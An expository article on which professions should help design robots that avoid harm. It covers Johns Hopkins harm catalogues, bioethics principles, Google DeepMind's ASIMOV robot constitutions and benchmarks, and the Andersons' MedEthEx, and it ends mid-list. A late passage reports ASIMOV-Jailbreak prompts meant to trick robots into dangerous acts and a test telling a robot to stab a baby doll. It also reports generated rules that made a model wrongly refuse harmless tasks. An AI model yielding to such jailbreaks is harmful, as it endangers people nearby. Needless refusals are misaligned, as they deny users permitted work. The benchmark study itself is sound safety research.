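# Which fields and professions should help design robots that act ethically

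## Robots that act ethically and the fields said to be needed

Robot ethics is a branch of applied ethics that covers how people should build and use robots, and how robots should behave when no person is directing each move. Robot behavior has become a practical concern in health care, where robots lift patients, deliver supplies and assist in surgery. These robots will sometimes hurt or wrong a person, or fail to help when they could have, so somebody has to decide in advance what they should do. Engineers decide by default because they write the software. Since machine ethics took shape as a field in the 2000s, philosophers, bioethicists and others have argued that engineers should not decide alone.

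### Ethics of robots and ethics for robots

Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, distinguish the ethics of robots from ethics for robots. The ethics of robots addresses people and their institutions. It covers questions such as whether a hospital should put a robot with a camera in a patient's bedroom, or whether an army may send out an armed drone with no pilot. Similar questions arise for any new technology. Ethics for robots consists of the rules or principles that a robot should follow in its own decisions, when no person is overseeing them. The best-known example is Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* draws much the same distinction between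 machines as objects, which people make and use, and machines as subjects.

In this usage, a robot's "decision" is a planned course of action or an intermediate goal, and Hutler and colleagues take no position on whether it requires a mind. Roboticists use "autonomy" to mean a machine's ability to operate without direct human instruction, whereas bioethicists use it to mean a patient's right to run his or her own life. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* warns against confusing the two, since more of one can mean less of the other.

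Most people writing on the subject doubt that robots are moral agents, but what robots do still raises ethical questions. Sedlakova (2026), in *What ethical AI and robots could mean*, holds that moral agency requires moral understanding, consciousness, responsibility and lived experience, all of which AI lacks, but she also thinks that a system can behave in line with people's values without being a moral agent. *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* (2018) points out that care robots make decisions with ethical consequences even when nobody has designed any ethics into them. For example, if a delivery robot keeps to one speed in a corridor full of people on crutches, the engineer who picked that speed, perhaps with the battery in mind, also picked a level of risk for those people.

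The philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent among machines, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An ethical impact agent merely has effects that matter morally (his example is the robot jockey). An implicit ethical agent has safe conduct built into it, like a sound autopilot, while an explicit one works out what to do by a formal method, such as estimating utility. A full ethical agent can make moral judgements and justify them, as an average adult can. Ethics for robots requires only the implicit and explicit kinds.

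Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, argue that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. A heart monitor in intensive care is used in matters of life and death, but nobody wants it to reflect on them. Corti, a system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, passes its finding to the operator, who decides. Where a machine can hurt people, they have usually put a guard on the blade or limited where the machine may run. In the two writers' view, people should want safe robots rather than moral ones.

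The objection is strong against anyone who wants robots to engage in moral reasoning. It is weaker against robot ethics in the plain sense of rules about what a robot may do, because an engineer who stops a robot from handing out a drink has given it such a rule, whether the engineer calls it a safety rule or an ethical one. The label still matters, because if robots need only ordinary safety rules, there is much less reason to involve philosophers and bioethicists.

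### Limited agents and competing duties

Robots that exist now, or will soon, are semi-autonomous agents, meaning that they make some choices without supervision but their ability to choose and act is limited in several respects. The term comes from Rieder, Hutler and Mathews, who object in *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Human Needs* (2020) to planning ethics for imaginary machines with human-level autonomy. A search-and-rescue dog, for example, can find people in rubble on its own, and a handler might train it to go to children first, but nobody would leave it to weigh one victim's chance of survival against another's life expectancy. Rieder and colleagues conclude that ethics for such agents should consist of principles and restrictions that protect human interests, and that this approach is permissible only while nobody is trying to build machines with human-level autonomy.

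Many writers on care robots draw the content of those principles from medicine. The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four principles of biomedical ethics, and *Unexpected Complications of Novel Deep Brain Stimulation Treatments* summarizes them for clinicians. The examples below apply them to robots.

- Respect for autonomy: act in line with the patient's own expressed preferences. An exercise robot stops when the patient wants to stop.
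- Nonmaleficence: do no harm. A floor-cleaning robot steers clear of an old man's walking frame.
- Beneficence: act in the patient's best interests. A home robot calls an ambulance when its owner falls.
- Justice: act fairly, with the wider population of patients in view. One lifting robot goes to the patient in greater need, and not to the one who called more loudly.

*Beyond the Metal Flesh* (2023) applies the four to care robots and adds explainability as a fifth, arguing that patients have a legitimate interest in knowing how a system reached a recommendation about their health.

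Each of the four principles is a prima facie duty, an idea from the moral philosopher W. D. Ross. It holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the case at hand. For example, a nurse who has promised to be back in ten minutes does no wrong by stopping to help a patient in cardiac arrest. The four principles don't determine which duty is weightier, and *Medical ethics*, an article in the *BMJ*, remarks that this disappoints people who expect to feed the facts into a computer and read off the answer. A roboticist is in the same position. The University of Washington's *Principles of Bioethics* adds that the principles are empty without accurate facts about the particular case. So a programmer who adopts them still needs those facts and a way to weigh the duties, and may have to get them from different people.

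### The claim of 2023

Brian Hutler, Travis Rieder, Debra Mathews, David Handelman and Ariel Greenberg wrote *Designing robots that do no harm*. Their employers included a philosophy department, a bioethics institute and an applied physics laboratory. Some of the group were developing what they call moral vision, software that would identify potential harms in a scene and specify which ones a robot should avoid. Hutler and colleagues wrote that completing it would require knowledge of biomedical ethics, neuroscience, law, economics and philosophy, as well as help from practitioners with experience in the role the robot is to fill. They said, for example, that nurses and surgical assistants should help design surgical robots.

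They said this about one project. Applying it to robots in general goes further, though they lean that way in their conclusion, where they ask that both scholarship and the experience of people in the relevant roles inform how a robot avoids harm. They say little about who would do what. They suggest that personal injury law can give some guidance on which harms a robot should be responsible for avoiding, but they list neuroscience and economics without giving either a task. Rieder and colleagues had earlier used neuroscience to compare the limits of machines with those of people and animals, which is useful for theory but not closely related to designing a ward robot.

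The claim that these people are needed can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The most modest reading of the claim that other fields are needed is that they supply facts engineers lack. A nurse, for example, knows which patients steady themselves on the furniture when they walk. This reading is fairly easy to test by giving the robot the missing fact and seeing whether it behaves better. It also requires the least collaboration, because an engineer can collect many such facts from a textbook or a few days on a ward, without including anyone from those fields in design decisions.

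A more demanding reading is that other fields supply moral judgement, because facts alone do not determine what people should do. Sedlakova points out that a study might show that lying is advantageous, but this would not make lying morally better. She wants ethicists to clarify concepts and examine trade-offs between values. She thinks people who work in the field of application have moral knowledge too, since they know what patients and colleagues may rightly expect there. The difficulty with this reading is that there is no set of known correct answers against which to check moral judgement. If ethicists write a robot's rules and other ethicists approve of the outcome, their agreement might reflect good judgement or only shared training.

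The remaining possibility is that taking part makes the result legitimate. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), a study of caregivers' views, one participant asked who takes the blame if a robot brings the wrong drug to the wrong room. Better navigation would make such errors rarer but would not settle who is to blame, which matters to caregivers because they may be blamed themselves. Expertise is a poor basis for legitimacy, though. A nurse on a design team does not represent other nurses unless they chose her, and she does not represent the patients. Sedlakova wants end users and the public involved even after technical, ethical and practical experts have contributed. Hutler and colleagues would leave large trade-offs, such as facial recognition against privacy, to democratic institutions, which suggests that they did not expect the fields on their list to provide legitimacy.

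### An invented case: water before surgery

In an invented case, a robot on a surgical ward brings patients drinks and blankets. One morning a patient asks it for water. He has an operation at eight and must take nothing by mouth until then, because fluid in the stomach can get into the lungs under anaesthetic.

The nurse would point out that operations get delayed. If the surgeon has moved this one to the afternoon, the fasting order in the record may be out of date and the man may be going thirsty unnecessarily.

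A bioethicist would say that a competent adult may refuse surgery, and may therefore drink water. The robot can decline to fetch the water, but it should not give a false reason or take a glass out of his hand.

The lawyer would ask who pays if the robot hands over the glass and the patient is harmed on the operating table, and would want a log of what the patient asked for and what the robot did.

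An economist would weigh the cost of a cancelled operation against the nurses' time, since a robot that calls a nurse at every request saves no work.

The neuroscientist would warn that a sedative or a bad night's sleep can stop a patient from keeping in mind an instruction he accepted the evening before, so his request is weak evidence that he has changed his mind.

The engineer would establish whether the robot has access to the record, whether it can tell which of two patients spoke, and what happens when the network is down.

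The nurse, the neuroscientist and the bioethicist might together arrive at a rule that, while a fasting order stands, the robot should bring no water, explain why, and call a nurse if the patient objects or the order looks old. The nurse and the neuroscientist have mostly contributed facts, while the bioethicist has contributed a judgement that the robot cannot make alone, because it depends on whether the patient is competent. Hutler and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a robot to decide whether a patient is choosing autonomously. Nobody has asked the patients on the ward what they think of a robot that refuses them water.

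A sceptic could fairly say that an engineer who had read the hospital's fasting policy and observed one night shift would have come close to the same rule. The medical order already settles much of the moral question. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a harder case, in which an elderly person at home asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. The choice is bad for the person making it, but there is no operation or medical order to rule it out, and more facts about alcohol would not settle what a good robot does. If the wider list of fields is useful anywhere, it is more likely to be in cases like this one.

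### Rival views, and what to ask of a real case

One rival view is that engineers with ordinary safety standards are enough. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins come close to this view when they ask for safe robots instead of moral ones. Another view is that the public should decide through its existing institutions. A third is that a machine can learn the rules from data about what people do or approve of. *Machine Ethics* (2023) objects to this third view on the grounds that nobody acts ethically simply by imitating others.

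Real projects can settle much of this if the same questions are asked about each, whereas the inventor of a hypothetical case decides what each expert knows. One question is who took part, and job titles are a misleading guide to that. *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (2026), which describes a 14-week series of workshops on designing healthcare robots, lists one participant as a healthcare worker and programmer with expertise in microbiology and immunology. The study separately identifies participants who worked in the facility their team was designing for, and only they clearly have the experience that the 2023 claim calls for.

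The earlier people join a robot project, the more they can influence it. A nurse consulted before the specification is written can say that the ward has no use for the robot, but once there is a finished prototype, the nurse can only suggest small changes, such as a better handle.

An ethicist can take part in a project without influencing its code. Stenseke (2022), in *Interdisciplinary Confusion and Resolution in the Context of Moral Machines*, describes disciplinary capture, in which the standards and methods of one field take precedence over those of another. Philosophers ask what a machine ought to do and engineers ask what it can do, and whichever group dominates tends to get its own kind of product. He cites a survey of 50 attempts to program ethics into machines, 28 of which were based on duties, outcomes or a combination of the two. He thinks this is because duties are easy to write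 as if-then statements, and outcomes as a quantity for the machine to maximise. Philosophers can also capture a project by insisting on concepts that nobody can turn into a program.

The question is whether the robot behaved differently because of what these people contributed, and who checked. A list of principles or a workshop that everyone enjoyed does not by itself change what a robot does.

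## Bioethicists and roboticists at Johns Hopkins: cataloguing harm

The group behind the 2023 claim had started work about five years earlier, with plans for a particular robot. Johns Hopkins University's Exploration of Practical Ethics programme gave faculty grants to study ethical problems across disciplines. One project brought together the university's Berman Institute of Bioethics and its Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). According to Drone Below's *Berman Institute of Bioethics Focuses on Robotics and Autonomous Vehicles*, a news item of November 2018, the team planned to develop an ethical framework for robots, build it into an existing robot, and assess how it changed the robot's behaviour. They meant to use Robo Sally, an APL machine with prosthetic arms that can handle objects much as a person does.

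In 2019 the group won a Discovery Award, a Johns Hopkins grant of up to $100,000 for teams with members from at least two divisions of the university. The university funded 32 of the 222 proposals it received that year. *APL Discovery Projects to Explore Disaster Health, Ethical Robots, School Safety*, a press release from Johns Hopkins APL, names four people on the robot project. Ariel Greenberg, a research scientist at APL, led it. He worked with David Handelman, a senior roboticist at APL, and two people from the Berman Institute: Travis Rieder, a philosopher and ethicist, and Debra Mathews, a geneticist and bioethicist.

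The Johns Hopkins team planned to use a catalogue of physical harms as the model for a larger one that would include psychological, emotional, dignitary, reputational and financial harms. Greenberg thought people everywhere more or less agree about physical harm, but that what damages someone's dignity or reputation varies a great deal between cultures. The team also wanted to study how context and time horizon affect how serious a harm is.

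The published work was more theoretical than the 2018 plan. Hutler and colleagues state that they analysed no data in their 2023 paper because the research was theoretical, and they report no trial on Robo Sally or any other robot. So far, the collaboration has produced an argument about robots' obligations to people and a design for software that would detect danger in a scene.

### Robots compared with children and animals

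Rieder and colleagues, all three at the Berman Institute when they published in 2020, began with the kind of agent a robot is. They approached this through semi-autonomous agents that people already know, such as animals, children and adults with diminished capacities, and asked what people owe to such agents and on their behalf. A dog's owner, for example, has duties to the dog and is also responsible if it bites someone.

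Rieder and colleagues drew on neuroscience to find where the comparison between machines and these natural agents fails. Parents, for example, restrict a four-year-old partly to protect other people and partly for the child's own sake, and they expect to lift the restrictions as the child matures. Nobody expects a delivery robot to mature, and there is little reason to think it has a welfare to protect, so its rules can serve people alone. Such rules might not be fair to a machine with human-level autonomy, which helps to explain the condition that the three attached to their conclusion.

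In the 2023 paper, Hutler and colleagues use the same comparison to explain why they would rather develop a training method designed for robots, as people have done for dogs over a very long time. Adults teach children morality through examples and hope the children will work out the general rule. A robot that learns from examples written for people may learn a rule that suits people but not robots, a worry the group raises about the machine-ethics work of Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson.

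### The Partnership Principle

Hutler and colleagues chose nonmaleficence as their test case because they thought hardly anyone would deny that a hospital robot should avoid doing harm. Their fairly strict version of the principle forbids an agent to cause harm directly and protects each person separately, so it rules out killing one patient to save five. It also treats causing harm as worse than allowing it, a distinction that Asimov's First Law blurs by forbidding both.

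To show that a principle for doctors and nurses also applies to their machines, the paper relies on what it calls the Partnership Principle. Under this principle, a person may work with an autonomous robot on a task only if that person knows, or reasonably believes, that the robot will not violate the person's own moral, ethical or legal obligations in carrying it out. For instance, a nurse who must not leave a confused patient alone on the edge of a bed may not hand the patient over to a robot that would.

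Hutler and colleagues offer a pragmatic reason and a moral one. The pragmatic reason is that partners with different rules get in each other's way, which the paper illustrates with a story from Immanuel Kant. A murderer comes to the door and asks for the owner of the house, and the servant lies that the owner is out. But the owner has heard the murderer, slips out the back, and runs into him there. Owner and servant wanted the same thing, but neither foresaw what the other would do. The moral reason is that people should not escape responsibility by giving their dirty work to a subordinate who follows laxer rules.

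The pragmatic reason is not enough to establish the group's claim that a robot should keep to a nurse's obligations. The owner in the story would have been safe if he had known what his servant was going to say, whatever rules the servant followed. Likewise, a robot could follow different rules from a nurse's without confusing her, as long as she knew them well. So the pragmatic reason only supports making robots predictable, and the group has to rely on the moral reason for its claim.

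The authors say that the principle is not an axiom and may not hold where a robot can do no significant harm. If a man's robot vacuum cleaner bumps into a woman's toe, he has arguably not broken his duty not to kick her. But if his self-driving car runs over her foot, he is morally responsible unless he could reasonably have believed that the car followed the moral principles that bind a driver, which they admit may be a very high bar.

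This standard is also hard for a nurse to meet, since nurses cannot inspect the robot's software and have to rely on someone else's testing. The Partnership Principle is a stronger argument for including practitioners in the design than the paper's remark about nurses and surgical assistants. If a robot has to keep to a nurse's obligations, its designers need to know what those obligations are in practice, including those no hospital has written down.

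This principle is in some tension with the view that robots need a morality of their own. A nurse may sometimes question whether a patient is deciding freely, while Hutler and colleagues doubt that a robot should. The two positions are compatible if the robot must avoid breaking the nurse's obligations but need not fulfil all of them. The nurse then handles whatever the robot cannot, and the paper leaves ethically complex tasks to trained professionals. This arrangement works only if the robot can tell when it has reached such a task.

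### What "do no harm" leaves open

Hutler and colleagues find four kinds of difficulty in carrying out this one principle: conceptual, technical, moral and political. They mostly do not say which fields on their list should address which difficulties, so this has to be inferred from the work each difficulty involves.

The conceptual difficulty is defining the robot's sphere of responsibility, the set of harms that it is the robot's job to avoid. An eldercare robot that cannot climb stairs is not responsible for preventing a fall on the second floor, but if it can hear the fall, it may be responsible for calling an ambulance. The sphere depends on the robot's abilities and assigned task, and it can include harms caused by failing to act. If a surgical robot's task includes removing a sponge and it leaves the sponge in the patient, it has caused the resulting infection, not merely allowed it.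 The authors use the term "robot responsibility" to make clear that they do not mean blame.

Philosophers have long studied the difference between doing harm and allowing it, and lawyers have long studied how far responsibility extends along a chain of events. But a surgical assistant is better placed than either to advise a designer on whether removing the sponge was part of the robot's task, because that depends on how an operating team divides its work.

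The technical difficulty is to list the harms people are vulnerable to in a form that a machine can use. A cleaning robot that touches someone's toe in a supermarket aisle does little harm, but one that knocks away an old person's cane may cause a serious injury. Harm can also be emotional. Elderly people can become as attached to AIBO, a robotic dog, as to a living animal, and a robot that inspires such attachment can cause distress. Engineers have to build the catalogue, but much of its content comes from medicine, psychology, and people who have seen patients fall.

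Even a complete list of harms would not tell the robot which of them matter in a given case. A surgeon's incision damages the body and would be an assault outside an operation. During surgery it is acceptable, but accidentally nicking an artery is not. Hutler and colleagues want the robot to recognise that in the surgical role a proper incision is no harm and a flawed one is, rather than weigh the cut against the benefit of the surgery, as a doctor and patient might when they choose a treatment.

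The robot must also recognise when to act and when to call a person. It may have to stop a small child from swallowing a button, but perhaps should not stop a competent adult from taking a risk. Biomedical ethics is directly relevant here, since consent separates surgery from assault. Judging whether an incision is flawed takes surgical experience.

The political difficulty concerns trade-offs that affect everyone. Hutler and colleagues propose that researchers interview a cross-section of the people affected about their needs and values before democratic institutions settle these trade-offs. Social scientists could do the interviews, though they are not on the group's list. Economists, who are on the list, could estimate what each trade-off would cost.

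The group also wants robots to explain themselves, which makes all four harder. It wants this so that a physiotherapy robot could report, at least to a technician, that it stopped bending a patient's arm because the bone might have broken. To do this, the robot needs an internal record of which harm it was avoiding and why, which is one reason the group put so much effort into the catalogue.

### How a harm ontology infers danger

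The project calls the robot's task moral-scene assessment. Greenberg (2020), in *Deciding Machines*, derived this task by analysing the first clause of Asimov's First Law, that a robot may not injure a human being. To obey that clause, a machine needs a way to determine what a human being is, how one can be injured, and what can cause the injury. Image-labelling programs do not distinguish things that can suffer from things that cannot. In Greenberg's scheme, the machine first identifies whatever in the scene has a mind, then determines what could endanger or help it, and finally chooses how to behave towards it.

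The harm ontology supplies the knowledge for this in the form of a knowledge graph, a network of items joined by labelled links. Hutler and colleagues describe the inference roughly as follows.

1. A computer-vision program identifies the objects in the scene and their attributes, such as hot, sharp or heavy.
2. The graph links these attributes to potential hazards, such as burns.
3. The vision program picks out the people present and their particular vulnerabilities.
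4. The graph links those vulnerabilities to the same hazards, which shows who is at risk from what.

On this account, an object is dangerous only in relation to a person. Object *o* endangers person *p* if *o* has some attribute *a*, *p* has some vulnerability *v*, and the graph connects *a* to *v* through a hazard.

Suppose a robot is clearing tables in the day room of a care home, where someone has left a bowl of peanuts on a low table. A resident with a nut allergy is sitting next to it, her two-year-old grandson is playing on the floor, and a care worker is standing at the window. The vision program labels the peanuts, and the graph supplies the information that they are small, hard and contain nut protein. The graph also links small, hard food to choking and nut protein to allergic reactions.

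The program estimates the boy's age from his size. The graph connects very young children to choking, because they chew badly and have narrow airways, so the first chain is complete. A camera cannot detect the resident's allergy, so the second chain is complete only if the robot can read the resident's care record. No chain leads to the care worker. With the care record, the robot finds two dangers in one bowl of peanuts. Although the peanuts stay the same, the choking danger ends when the boy goes home.

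The graph does not specify what the robot should do in either case. Moving the bowl out of the boy's reach seems clearly right. The grandmother has probably lived with her allergy for decades and might resent a robot taking her food away, so a polite warning, or no action, may be enough. Hutler and colleagues would treat this as a question of moral salience and robot responsibility, and would settle it in advance with people who know such homes.

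A more practical weakness of the scheme is that a person or a program has to link each attribute to the vulnerabilities it can harm. A graph with 1,000 attributes and 200 vulnerabilities has 200,000 possible pairs, most of them harmless. If a harmful pair isn't linked, the robot gets no warning and treats the scene as safe.

### Finding harms in verbs

*Machine Understanding of Harms* (Jebari and Greenberg, 2026) proposes a way to find the missing entries. Joseph Jebari works in philosophy and medical humanities at Howard University and the Georgetown-Howard Center for Medical Humanities and Health Justice, so a philosopher is once again working with a researcher from APL. They start from what they call thick harm verbs, such as "puncture", "crush" and "poison". Philosophers call a concept thick when it both describes and evaluates something. "Poison" implies a mechanism and also that something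 bad has happened to someone.

The method is to take such a verb and identify what it implies about the objects involved, their properties, the mechanism and the conditions under which it works. "Puncture" would imply a pointed object harder than the surface it meets, enough force behind it, and a skin or membrane that ought to stay whole. "Poison" would imply a substance, a dose, a way into the body, and perhaps a delay before anyone notices. Even this rough analysis is useful to an engineer because it shows that a camera can detect most of what matters for a puncture but almost nothing of what matters for a poisoning, for which the robot would have to read labels or records.

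Human analysts direct the analysis with help from large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The analysis produces a specification of features that engineers can use to build a harm ontology. Jebari and Greenberg's abstract describes a demonstration of the method with current language models but reports no test on a robot. Eight years after the plan for Robo Sally, the project had a better way to write the catalogue but no published evidence that a robot with the catalogue harms fewer people.

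Verbs are a sensible source for a catalogue of harms, because speakers of a language have had a long time to notice how people get hurt. They may be especially useful for the non-physical harms that the group wanted to add in 2019, since English has plenty of words like "humiliate", "snub" and "swindle". The method is likely to be weaker for harms that develop slowly, without any single act. A patient whom nobody turns in bed develops pressure sores, and an old man whose robot fetches everything for him loses the strength to walk. No everyday verb covers either case, though most nurses would think of both immediately.

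### Robot constitutions and hospital records

While the Johns Hopkins group was cataloguing harms, a team at Google DeepMind tried to derive rules for robots from data. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall that in 2009 roboticists dismissed Asimov's laws as impossible to program because they were in English. Language models have removed that obstacle. They define a robot constitution as a list of rules in ordinary language that the designer places at the start of the model's instructions. The model then checks whether a proposed action breaks any of them.

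The process starts with an ordinary picture from a home or office. One model suggests something that would make the scene more dangerous, such as a chainsaw or a small child, and an image generator adds it. The first model then invents situations for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each, and writes rules that would prevent the bad ones. The chainsaw led to a rule against ever pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. Later steps merge and amend the rules. To amend a rule, the model invents a case in which the rule goes wrong, rewrites the rule to handle it, and repeats this until it finds no more such cases.

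One amendment shows what can go wrong when no philosopher reviews a robot's rules. Under Asimov's First Law, a robot might refuse to perform life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient, which is the incision problem. The automatic amendment requires the robot to minimise total harm instead of avoiding harm to anyone. This permits the operation, but it could also give the robot a reason to sacrifice one patient for five. Hutler and colleagues define nonmaleficence specifically to exclude that. Sermanet and colleagues warn more generally that maximising the overall good can hurt individuals.

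They built a benchmark called ASIMOV to test the constitutions. Part of it comes from a surveillance system that collects injury reports from about 100 emergency departments in the United States. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of Google's models, turned 338,265 cases from 2023 into short scenes told by the person at risk. In one, a 68-year-old woman is about to stand on a kitchen chair to reach a high shelf. The hospital records were used only for testing, since the rules in the generated constitutions came from the pictures. The full benchmark has about 2.9 million instructions, but people labelled only 1,140 items, and the scores depend on those labels.

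A score is the percentage of cases in which the model's verdict on an action matches the human one, so guessing gives about 50%. The team compared 339 constitutions. They also ran each test with the model instructed to swap good and bad, to see how much of the right behaviour came from the written rules and how much from the model's training.

| Rules given to the model | Normal | Good and bad swapped | Average |
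|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Hippocratic Oath | 85.6% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The team's headline figure of 84.3% is the average in the last row. In normal use, the gain over having no rules is only about four points, and part of it may come from how the question was worded, because a model without a constitution got a vaguer one. The three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3% in normal use, close to the best long one. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that a result like this reflects the underlying model more than the constitution, since three words contain so little information.

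Bioethicists and roboticists at Johns Hopkins argue that "do no harm" is much harder than it looks. In 2023 the difficulty was that somebody had to spell out what harm is. A language model has been trained on a great deal of what people have written about harm and can fill in much of the meaning unaided. The long constitution helps most when the model's own sense of good and bad fails, but it is nearly 300,000 characters long, so few people would read it, and it slows the robot down.

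In a live test over a video call, the model wrongly ruled against cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also ruled against cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing, but the team declined to call this an error because people disagree about it. One generated rule barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. Sermanet and colleagues would delete that rule in most places but note that a healthcare establishment might want it. They say that people should review every constitution before use and adapt it to the place, and that their own examples are for research, not for work that needs safety guarantees.

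### From naming a risk to acting safely

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second, more demanding version of the benchmark. It has 319 injury scenes written in text, 287 short videos made with a video generator, and 164 pictures with rules about what a particular robot body can safely do. Five people rated each injury scene and each video. In one scene, a three-year-old has put a pill from his grandmother's pill case into his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury and its severity, then judge whether telling the grandmother would reduce the risk.

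The best models of September 2025 named the likely injury correctly in 92.3% of the written scenes on average. They did worse at judging actions, with a top score of 74% for predicting how an action would change the risk. On video, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 40 points and Claude Opus 4.1's by 27. Results were worst on pictures, where models had to point out objects that the robot could handle within its stated limits and broke those limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. After training on just 200 further examples, one of Google's robot models broke the limits less often than all the others.

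In this version, expert knowledge came from documents. Jindal and colleagues used international safety standards for industrial robots to set the limits on lifting, gripping and so on. They also discarded scenes on which the raters disagreed too much. This is good practice for building a reliable answer key, but it removes the contested cases, where an ethicist would be most useful.

Google has since moved from questions about scenes towards tests of what a robot would do. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic along with its Gemini Robotics 2 models. According to Digital Trends' *Google’s new AI gives robots better balance, smarter hands, and teamwork capabilities*, the benchmark tests whether a robot can recognise when to refuse a risky action or ask a person for help. Hutler and colleagues had similarly wanted robots to hand decisions over to people. Carolina Parada,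 Google DeepMind's head of robotics, gave the reason in Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*: robots are entering many more kinds of situation, which bring a lot of uncertainty.

The next release, in November 2026, was ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of 1,500 prompts designed to trick a robot into doing something dangerous. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* gives the company's own safety rates, 98.8% for the new system and 73.5% for its predecessor. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, a Romanian news report, describes earlier tests on physical robots by a group called Robocurve. The robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27% of trials, and in 88% when the researchers blurred the camera images. In one trial, the researchers put a baby doll next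 to a baguette and told the robot to stab the object that was not the bread. Robocurve's figures do not measure the same thing as Google's, but the increase from 27% to 88% shows how much a robot's safety depends on what it can see.

Outside researchers have also questioned what benchmarks of this type measure. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgements do not show whether a model understands the hazards around it. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks about a single moment and 540 about a sequence of events. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, treats ASIMOV-Agentic as necessary but insufficient, because a good score does not determine what a given robot is allowed to do at a given site.

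### What the data replaces

The data-driven approach replaces much of the cataloguing. Nobody at Google had to draw a link from peanuts to allergies, since Sermanet and colleagues could cite serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy as the sort of mistake a model should recognise. Hospital records also contain odd accidents that no panel of experts would think of. If the 2023 claim means only that other fields supply facts engineers lack, engineers now have much less need to work alongside experts, because models have learned many of those facts from text.

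However, the records cover only injuries that took someone to an emergency department. They leave out humiliation and fraud, and they may miss falls on hospital wards because those patients are already in hospital. The cases are also accidents among people, often with nobody else involved, so they provide little evidence of how a strong machine might hurt someone it is lifting. Nurses who have used mechanical hoists know more about that risk.

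Moral judgement is also still needed. The ASIMOV benchmarks use raters' answers as the standard of right behaviour. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that desirability is subjective and think that voters should represent the people a robot will serve, with separate votes for a factory and a hospital. They left this out of their study because it would be a large undertaking. Someone has to decide whose votes count on a hospital ward, and what to do when most people approve of something that wrongs a few.

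The two approaches have become more alike. Jebari and Greenberg use language models to help fill the catalogue, and Google asks people to edit what its models write. The catalogue's advantage is that an engineer can trace a warning to a particular link and correct it. A model with a constitution can cite the rule it applied, as it did with the banana, but may still apply the rule badly.

These results also make one of the group's comparisons look outdated. In 2023 Hutler and colleagues doubted that robots had a better sense of what is morally salient than dogs, which have evolved alongside people for thousands of years. That was reasonable when they submitted the paper in February of that year, but it is hard to maintain for systems that can read about a child with a pill in his mouth and name the danger. A narrower version of their doubt still holds. A model can be good at recognizing danger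 in text and much worse at recognizing it through a camera or in a particular robot body, and people have far less experience training robots than training dogs.

### Who was missing at Johns Hopkins

The Johns Hopkins authors cover two fields on their own list well, philosophy and biomedical ethics, and they bring robotics, which they take for granted in the list. The other fields are mostly absent. The bioethicists read neuroscience literature, but the press release describes nobody on the team as a neuroscientist. No author gives an affiliation in law or economics, though affiliations do not show what people studied, and one of the philosophers could well have legal training.

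No nurse, care worker or surgical assistant appears among the authors or on the named team, so the 2023 call for practitioners' help describes something the group still lacked. The call has some authority as the judgement of people who had tried to do the work without practitioners. It is not evidence that a nurse would have changed the catalogue, because nobody compared a version made with nurses to one made without them.

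The robot ethics team could easily have found nurses. The other two APL-led projects that won Discovery Awards in 2019, on disaster care and school safety, each had a member from the Johns Hopkins School of Nursing.

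## Biomedical ethicists and the medication-reminder robot

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, put a principle from biomedical ethics into a working robot years before the Johns Hopkins group made its plans for Robo Sally. They started with ethicists' verdicts on particular cases rather than a list of harms, and used a program to search for a rule that would produce the same verdicts. Their work therefore tests the stronger reading of the 2023 claim, which is that other fields supply moral judgement as well as facts.

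Their first program, Jeremy, followed the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham. For each person an action would affect, the user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure it would bring, from 2 to −2, and how likely that was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplied the two numbers and added up the products, so a very pleasant result (2) with a middling chance (0.5) counted for 1. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) explain in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* that this was not enough, because utilitarian arithmetic can recommend killing one unimportant person to save five important ones, which most ethicists reject.

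Anderson and colleagues turned instead to Ross's prima facie duties. Ross relied on intuition to settle conflicts between these duties, and the group objected that this lets people justify whatever they feel like doing by calling the convenient duty the most important. They hoped a computer could derive a better method from cases on which ethicists already agreed.

### Scoring a refusal of treatment

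MedEthEx is a program that advises health workers on one type of dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment that a health worker recommends, and the worker must either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal as final. The right choice depends largely on whether the refusal is fully autonomous. Anderson and colleagues consider a refusal fully autonomous when the patient understands the situation and is free from both outside constraints, such as a lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain or an irrational fear. A competent patient's refusal may not meet this standard.

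The group chose medicine partly because biomedical ethicists agree with one another more than other applied ethicists do, and partly because one member had a background in the subject. They relied on that member and on a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock for the verdicts.

1. An ethicist scores both actions on nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. The scale runs from −2 for a serious violation of the duty to +2 for the greatest satisfaction of it.
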